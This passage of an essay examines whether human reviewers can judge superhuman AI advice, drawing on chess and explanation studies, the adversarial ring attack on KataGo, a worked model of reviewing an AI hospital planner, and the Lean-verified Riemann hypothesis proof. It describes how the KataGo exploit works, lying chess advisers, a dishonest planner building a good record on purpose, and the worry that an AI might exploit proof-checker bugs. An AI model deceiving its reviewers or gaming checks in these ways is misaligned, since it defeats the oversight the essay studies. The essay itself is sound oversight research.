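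When players disagreed with an unknown adviser, those in the higher-rated half kept their own answer 80% of the time and those in the lower-rated half 64%. The higher-rated players' greater reluctance to switch was reasonable up to a point, because an unknown adviser was right 45% of the time on average (halfway between 75% and 15%), hardly more often than those players on their own.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

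Explaining a verdict may give people something to check. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, built an AI adviser for chess and observed in an online experiment how far people trusted and followed it. People with more expertise trusted it less. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations may be overrated for users who know little about the subject but are vital for experts.

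In chess, a reason may help people judge advice only if they know enough to understand it. "The bishop on e7 guards g5" is a good reason not to sacrifice on h7, but only for someone who knows what the knight would do on g5. A beginner can read the sentence and be no better able to judge the advice.

An explanation that makes experts more willing to follow an AI helps them when the AI is right and harms them when it is wrong, so more trust doesn't by itself mean better judgement. To test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, researchers have to include some wrong advice from the AI.

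Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers the output of a program that reads handwritten digits. The researchers selected the answers, 43% of which were wrong. Each answer came with three similar examples from the program's training data as an explanation. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals and half were in Kannada, an Indian script the participants were unlikely to know. Participants took longer with the Kannada digits and found it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Since each person saw both scripts, the difference comes from what they knew about the digits and not from how clever or careful they were.

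Explanations can sway even people who know the subject, though. Ford and Keane describe earlier experiments by Kenny and colleagues with familiar numerals, in which people who saw explanations rated the program's errors as less wrong than people who didn't. They still recognised the errors, but found them more excusable.

More recent work suggests that many people hardly use explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports the unexpected finding that participants in an online experiment often spent little time on them. In a 2025 experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany, managers who already knew something about AI found recruiting software's explanations helpful and trustworthy, but the explanations did not improve their objective understanding. The more complex explanations may even have reduced it.

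*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) includes a chess experiment on forks and pins with a placebo, which researchers need to separate the effect of a reason from the effect of merely being offered one. Some learners see a recommended move without an explanation, some get an explanation they can act on, and some get the placebo, which looks like a reason but has no useful content. All the recommended moves are correct, so the experiment tests learning. Testing judgement would require equally fluent explanations for bad moves.

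Some kinds of explanation do seem to help people judge an AI's advice. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* reports an experiment in which 501 people decided whether to trust an AI that identifies mushrooms, where a wrong decision could be fatal. The experiment compared three kinds of explanation, including highlighted parts of the photo, and pictures of similar mushrooms improved decisions the most. A person can compare two pictures without knowing how the AI works.

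Doctors reading X-rays showed something similar. When AI advice came with an annotation on the image, doctors in internal and emergency medicine made better diagnoses, while radiologists did not improve significantly. This seems to contradict the finding that explanations mainly help experts, but the doctors who benefited were not novices. They knew enough to check the marked spot but could not reliably find it without help, as radiologists presumably could. Explanations may be most useful to people between novice and expert.

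Ford and Keane also mention an investing experiment by Dikman and Burns, which comes closest to giving people grounds for overruling an AI. All the participants were non-experts, and the AI assistant was sometimes wrong. Some participants also learned why particular factors matter in an investment. They made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and trusted it less. Because they received knowledge about investing rather than an argument for the AI's recommendation, they could use it to reject the recommendation. But the information may just have made them cautious, which would look the same whenever the AI mistakenly recommended something risky.

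### KataGo's blind spot

The advisers who lied in the chess games knew their advice was bad. A superhuman engine can also be badly wrong without anyone intending it, and the players who have learned the most from it may be the least likely to notice.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go engine KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but human amateurs could easily beat the program.

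The attacking program won by exploiting a mistake KataGo makes about one kind of group. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker makes a small, safe group inside KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses all the stones in it and the game.

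Suppose KataGo's ring of stones has eight liberties and the attacker's stones around it have 11. The attacker needs eight moves to capture the ring, and KataGo needs 11 to capture the attacker's stones first, so KataGo is losing by three moves. A club player can see this by counting empty points. One suspected cause of KataGo's error is that its network passes information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, that information returns to where it started, so the network counts some liberties more than once. If it counts 14 liberties instead of eight, it rates the ring as safe. The search often fails to correct this because the network also guides which moves the search examines, and it gives low priority to moves that rescue a group it rates as safe.

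In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, learned the attack from the program's games and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Shin Jinseo, a far better player, lost one of his 2026 games despite starting with two extra stones. Pelrine can't have won by copying moves, since KataGo chose its own replies and the rings came out differently each time, so he must have known what the attack depends on.

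A player who has only absorbed KataGo's evaluations will make the same mistake. If they have memorised the evaluations, they will remember that such positions are good for the side with the ring. If they have trained their judgement on thousands of them, they will feel that the ring is safe. They can't discover the error by changing a feature of the position and watching the evaluation, because the evaluation itself is wrong. A second engine may not help either, since Wang and colleagues' attack also worked against other strong Go programs. But a player who can work out whether a group lives will see that the ring is in danger, whatever win rate the engine shows.

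Human understanding deserves only limited credit here. Professionals had studied with engines for about five years without exposing the weakness, and another program found it. A player who can count liberties knows what to do with a ring on the board, but wouldn't know from that alone to look for rings. A player who overruled KataGo at every disagreement would usually be wrong. Overruling it about a ring is reasonable because the count has a definite answer, which a weaker player can get right.

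KataGo's developers have since added ring positions to its training, and its newer networks are much harder to beat with the original attack. But in 2024, researchers including Gleave and Pelrine trained new attackers against three defences: KataGo's extra training, repeated training against a series of attackers, and a network with a different design. The new attackers won about 90% of their games against KataGo with the extra training and about 80% against each of the others, mostly with variations on the same ring.

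## Which kind of learning lets a reviewer judge an AI's plan

A club player can overrule KataGo about a ring of stones by counting the liberties. Few plans outside Go can be checked with such a simple count. A reviewer, the person who must approve or reject an AI's plan, also has to decide before anyone knows how the plan turns out.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

Suppose that an AI which plans a hospital's work proposes moving most planned operations from Monday to Saturday. (The hospital is invented, and so are all the numbers about reviewers below.)

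The reviewer has to understand what the change is for. Emergency patients fill the beds on Mondays, and people who have an operation on Saturday could be home by then. The reviewer also has to compare the plan with alternatives, such as sending more patients home on Sundays, and find where it is most likely to fail, which here is Sunday staffing. If no physiotherapist works that day, the Saturday patients can't leave, and on Monday they still occupy the beds the plan was meant to free. The reviewer must also notice when the plan no longer fits. Otherwise, if the hospital opens a separate emergency ward next year, its surgeons might keep working Saturdays for years without a reason.

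A reviewer who has learned the AI's earlier plans by rote approves the next one because it looks familiar. They may be able to recite its purpose, because the AI printed it under the plan, just as Ryle's chess player can recite every maxim. But they can compare the plan with alternatives only if the AI listed them, and they know only the failures on their checklist. They do worst when circumstances change, because the plan still looks like the one that worked. Chess players who copy the bishop sacrifice on h7 go wrong in the same way when Black's bishop stands on e7.

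A manager with trained judgement has seen hundreds of schedules and how they turned out. They may sense that sending patients home on Sundays would work better, and they may be right more often than a colleague with good arguments. This judgement is probably the most useful thing for comparing plans, since people can rarely tell from a reason how much an option is worth. But the manager can't say where a plan would fail, so nobody can fix that part or check whether the manager's unease is justified. The manager will also notice a change in circumstances only if it feels like something they have seen before.

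The manager also gets much poorer training than a Go player. When a professional reviews a game, KataGo scores every move by the same standard. The manager sees only one result from a hospital schedule, after several months, and a wave of flu may have caused it. After 20 years, the manager may be much more confident without having gained much judgement.

A reviewer with conceptual understanding knows that the plan depends on the Saturday patients leaving before Monday. From this they can work out that anything delaying those departures is a weak point, that anything else that empties beds by Monday is an alternative, and that the plan loses its purpose if the Monday peak disappears. They can do this without having met the situation before, so conceptual understanding does best at finding failure points and noticing changes. It helps less in choosing between two plans that both make sense.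 It can also be wrong, and a reviewer who can explain a plan fluently has little reason to doubt the explanation.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose that 5% of the AI's plans have a serious flaw. A copyist approves 98% of plans, whether sound or flawed. A second reviewer, who has some ability to judge, rejects 60% of the flawed plans and 10% of the sound ones.

| Out of 1,000 plans | Flawed | Sound | Share that is flawed |
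|---|---|---|---|
| All the AI's plans | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Plans the copyist approves | 49 | 931 | 5% |
| Plans the second reviewer approves | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Plans the second reviewer rejects | 30 | 95 | 24% |

The copyist's approval does not change the risk that a plan is flawed, and only one of the 20 plans the copyist rejects is flawed. The second reviewer's approval cuts the risk by more than half, and an objection raises it almost fivefold.

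The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds of a flaw after an objection = odds before × (share of flawed plans rejected ÷ share of sound plans rejected)

A rejection by the second reviewer raises the odds that a plan is bad from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24%. For the copyist the fraction is 2 ÷ 2, so a rejection leaves the odds unchanged. A stricter copyist who rejected 30% of all plans would be no more informative and would reject far more good ones.

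An objection is much less likely to be correct when the AI is better. If only 1% of 1,000 plans are flawed, the second reviewer rejects 6 of the 10 flawed plans and 99 of the 990 sound ones. Only 5.7% of those objections (6 out of 105) are correct, although the reviewer is as good as before. Vetoing a plan because of an objection then makes sense only if approving a flawed plan does more than 16 times as much damage as losing a sound one. When 24% of objections are correct, the damage only has to be about three times as great.

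Since only 5.7% of the objections are right, the reviewer should ask a question before vetoing, such as who will discharge the Saturday patients on Sunday. Asking takes little time. If the answers confirm 80% of the real flaws and wrongly confirm 10% of the false alarms, about 15 of the 105 objections survive, and about a third of those are right. A reviewer who can explain the objection has an advantage here, because someone who only feels uneasy may have the same rejection rates but can't ask a question that would settle the matter.

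Nobody knows these rates in practice, but an organisation could estimate them by planting flawed plans among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

### Approval learned from the planner

The 60% also depends on how the reviewer learned to judge plans. An AI discards plans it rates badly, so the flawed plans that reach the reviewer are mostly ones whose flaws the AI can't detect. A reviewer who learned from the AI's own ratings will be bad at spotting these flaws, because they learned mainly to spot the ones the AI can detect.

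A reviewer who has learned the AI's mistakes could still do very well on a test made up of other people's bad plans. But the same reviewer might reject 10% of the AI's flawed plans and 10% of its sound ones, in which case their objections would not help identify the flawed plans. A Go player who has learned from KataGo to treat a ring of stones as safe has the same problem, however good their judgement is elsewhere.

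In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists decide which colleagues to believe. In what Kitcher calls direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with the scientist's own opinions on the subject. In indirect calibration, the scientist relies only on people they have already assessed directly. Both methods start from the scientist's own opinions. A reviewer who got every opinion from the planner can follow either method, but the assessment won't be independent, because it will only compare the planner with itself.

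Programmers who check mathematical proofs have had to think about the same problem. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step, and a small program called the kernel makes the final check. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that they won't share a bug. This became more urgent in 2026, when AI got very good at finding bugs and some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an AI do this unasked.

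Two reviewers catch many more flawed plans if their mistakes are unrelated. If each independently misses 40% of flawed plans, both miss only 16%, or 8 out of 50. If both learned from the planner and miss the same plans, 20 get past them, as with a single reviewer. Independent reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each objects to 10% of sound plans, together they would object to 19%.

A reviewer can preserve some independence from the AI by writing down an assessment before seeing its rating, as some players choose a move before checking the engine's.

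### Deferring to a good record

All this assumes that the reviewer should judge the plan's content. The reviewer could instead defer, accepting the plan because of who or what proposed it. People routinely defer to doctors and engineers, often rightly.

Goldman doubts the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because a listener can have evidence about the speaker. Whether to believe a stranger's sophisticated mathematical claim depends partly on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. A juror who didn't see the crime can find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is.

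An AI's track record is evidence of this kind. If an AI has produced 300 plans without a serious flaw, its flaw rate is probably below 1%, because an AI with a 1% flaw rate would do that only about 5% of the time. A reviewer with a weak understanding who vetoed such an AI's plans at every doubt would do more harm than good, as the 99 lost plans in the second calculation show. At this level of reliability, a reviewer needs a fairly good understanding to do better by judging the plans than by trusting the AI.

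Records also have weaknesses. Somebody has to find out which of the 300 plans were flawed, and outside games that can take years. A record also covers only the conditions in which the AI earned it. KataGo's wins didn't reveal its trouble with rings, because its opponents hadn't been aiming for them. A dishonest planner could build a good record on purpose. One of the liars in the LessWrong chess games meant to give good advice until the player trusted it.

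### Checking a refutation

Reviewers can often check a flaw that someone else has found, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. A single failure is enough to show that a plan is flawed, but showing that it is sound means accounting for everything that could go wrong.

The bishop sacrifice on h7 fails if Black can safely take the knight on g5, and a club player can demonstrate this on a board in a minute. Anyone can refute the hospital plan just as concretely by looking at the rota and seeing that no physiotherapist works on Sunday.

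A reviewer could ask a second AI to attack every plan and then judge only the attacks. This is much less work than judging the plans and doesn't require fully understanding them, but the reviewer must still follow each attack to its end. One reader who judged two AIs' chess arguments could no longer follow them after about three moves. If the second AI finds no flaws, the reviewer also has to trust that it searched properly, and an AI with the same training as the planner would probably overlook the same things.

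### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has gone furthest in dispensing with understanding. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about how closely the distribution of prime numbers follows its expected pattern. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI, Claude.

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its checks by the next day, but it came without a paper explaining it in ordinary language. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was more like 60,000.

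The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. First, the statement is the correct one, taken from Lean's main library, Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Second, dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines is exactly the Mathlib statement. Fourth, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the raw proof, and two of them have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

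Checking the proof did not require anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The results come from separately written programs with fixed rules, and other people got the same result, so the checks do not depend on trusting Claude.

People still had to understand which statement had been proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that set out the four tests, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of how this goes wrong. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The two-line version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile, so somebody would eventually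 notice the error. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to catch, because its proof compiles.

OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4.

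Reading the statement can be a lot of work. When the company Axiom verified the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, the definitions that the statement depends on took up about 5,600 lines. The blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was short and experts had already agreed on it, so the reviewers had very little to understand, though they still had to understand it.

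### Why mathematicians still want explanations

Mathematicians disagree about whether a certificate is enough. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a formal proof is the best kind of proof.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons that don't rest on anyone's testimony. In principle, a person can go through an ordinary proof without trusting anyone else, but with a proof of 17 million lines, they have to trust the checkers and the people who ran them.

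This is deference again, but to something far better tested than an expert's word. Ordinary proofs need trust too, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, since mathematicians constantly use results from other fields that they haven't checked. Hales has the better case on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But the certificate doesn't give anyone the ideas behind the proof, which people need if they want to adapt it to another problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that explains the new ideas. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne talk about the proof on 1 December, ten days after the certificate had confirmed it.

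STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made explanation a condition of entry for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC justifies this by saying that AI tools now let people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their result or suggest what to try next, and the conference exists partly for those conversations. STOC also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800.

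Every submission therefore needs a video of an author explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the key ideas and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to appear in the recording and give the talk. Reviewers needn't watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The video is a fairly weak test of understanding. An author can memorize an AI's explanation as easily as a chess player memorizes an opening, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. Asking what would break if one assumption were dropped would be harder to prepare for, because the memorized explanation might not cover that case. Still, the rule checks understanding separately from correctness, and the committee describes all its new policies as experiments.

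STOC also lets authors and reviewers use language models, and expects reviewers to use them "to support, not replace, their judgment". If an author and a reviewer rely on the same model, both may miss an error that the model can't detect.

### Plans without a win condition

Checkmate decides a chess game, and a Lean proof either passes or fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky worries that this includes making better AI. Work that nobody can definitely test is also a problem for a reviewer, because every substitute for understanding is less reliable there.

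The hospital plan's goal might be shorter waiting times, which the hospital could achieve by turning patients away. As with the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem, the written goal differs from the intended one, but here no compiler will ever report the difference. In mathematics, experts could agree on one statement and leave the rest to a program. Deciding what counts as success is a large part of the work in a plan like this one, and people may disagree about it even after the results are in.

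Refutations are also less conclusive. Anyone can check an objection about the Sunday rota, but an objection that nurses will resign if they have to work every Saturday is a prediction. The AI can answer with another prediction, and the reviewer can't play out a line of moves to see which is right. The AI's track record helps only as far as earlier hospitals resembled this one, and the hospital can't go back to January to try the other plan.

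Some parts of the plan still have a definite answer that a reviewer can check separately. For example, a program can test whether the rota breaks any working-time rules and whether there are enough beds under the AI's own assumptions. The hospital could also try the plan on one ward for two months, but it would first need to decide what would count as failure, and that takes a reviewer who knows what the plan is for. A reviewer who thought the goal was to use idle operating theatres would measure how busy the theatres were on Saturdays and report a success even if beds were still full on Mondays.

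### Understanding only part of a plan

When a planner is much stronger than its reviewer, the reviewer often can't follow the reasons for its plans. The four grandmasters still failed more than half of the new puzzles after DeepMind taught them AlphaZero's ideas. Some good moves may have no short explanation, because they work only in that every line happens to turn out well.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, is more hopeful. In an August talk, *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and argued from the history of mathematics that people or machines might be able to find these explanations efficiently. If that is right, an engine's surprising habits have reasons that somebody could discover. It remains a conjecture, and a good explanation could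 still be too long for a reviewer to work through in an afternoon.

Partial understanding is still useful, particularly if it is solid. Suppose a reviewer can judge only one kind of flaw, which accounts for 30% of all flaws, but always judges it correctly. Out of 1,000 plans with 50 flawed ones, this reviewer stops 15 and approves the other 985, so the share of approved plans that are flawed falls from 5% to 3.6%. The second reviewer in the table reduced it to 2.3% but also rejected 95 sound plans, while this one rejects none. If only 1% of plans are flawed, the narrow reviewer's objections are still always right and justify a veto, while the second reviewer's are right 5.7% of the time. A Go player who counts the liberties of a ring has this kind of knowledge.

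A reviewer can also choose plans they can follow. In his third game against KataGo, Shin Jinseo deliberately gave up points to keep the position simple, which he could do because he had a head start. Suppose a complicated plan is worth 100 if it is sound and −200 if it is flawed. The reviewer can't judge it, so the risk of a flaw stays at 5% and the plan is worth 85 on average. A simpler plan is worth 95 if it is sound and −200 if it is flawed, but the reviewer can judge it, which lowers the risk to 2.3%. It is worth about 88 on average. If the simpler plan were worth only 90 when sound, its average would fall to about 83, and the reviewer would do better to trust the AI's complicated plan.
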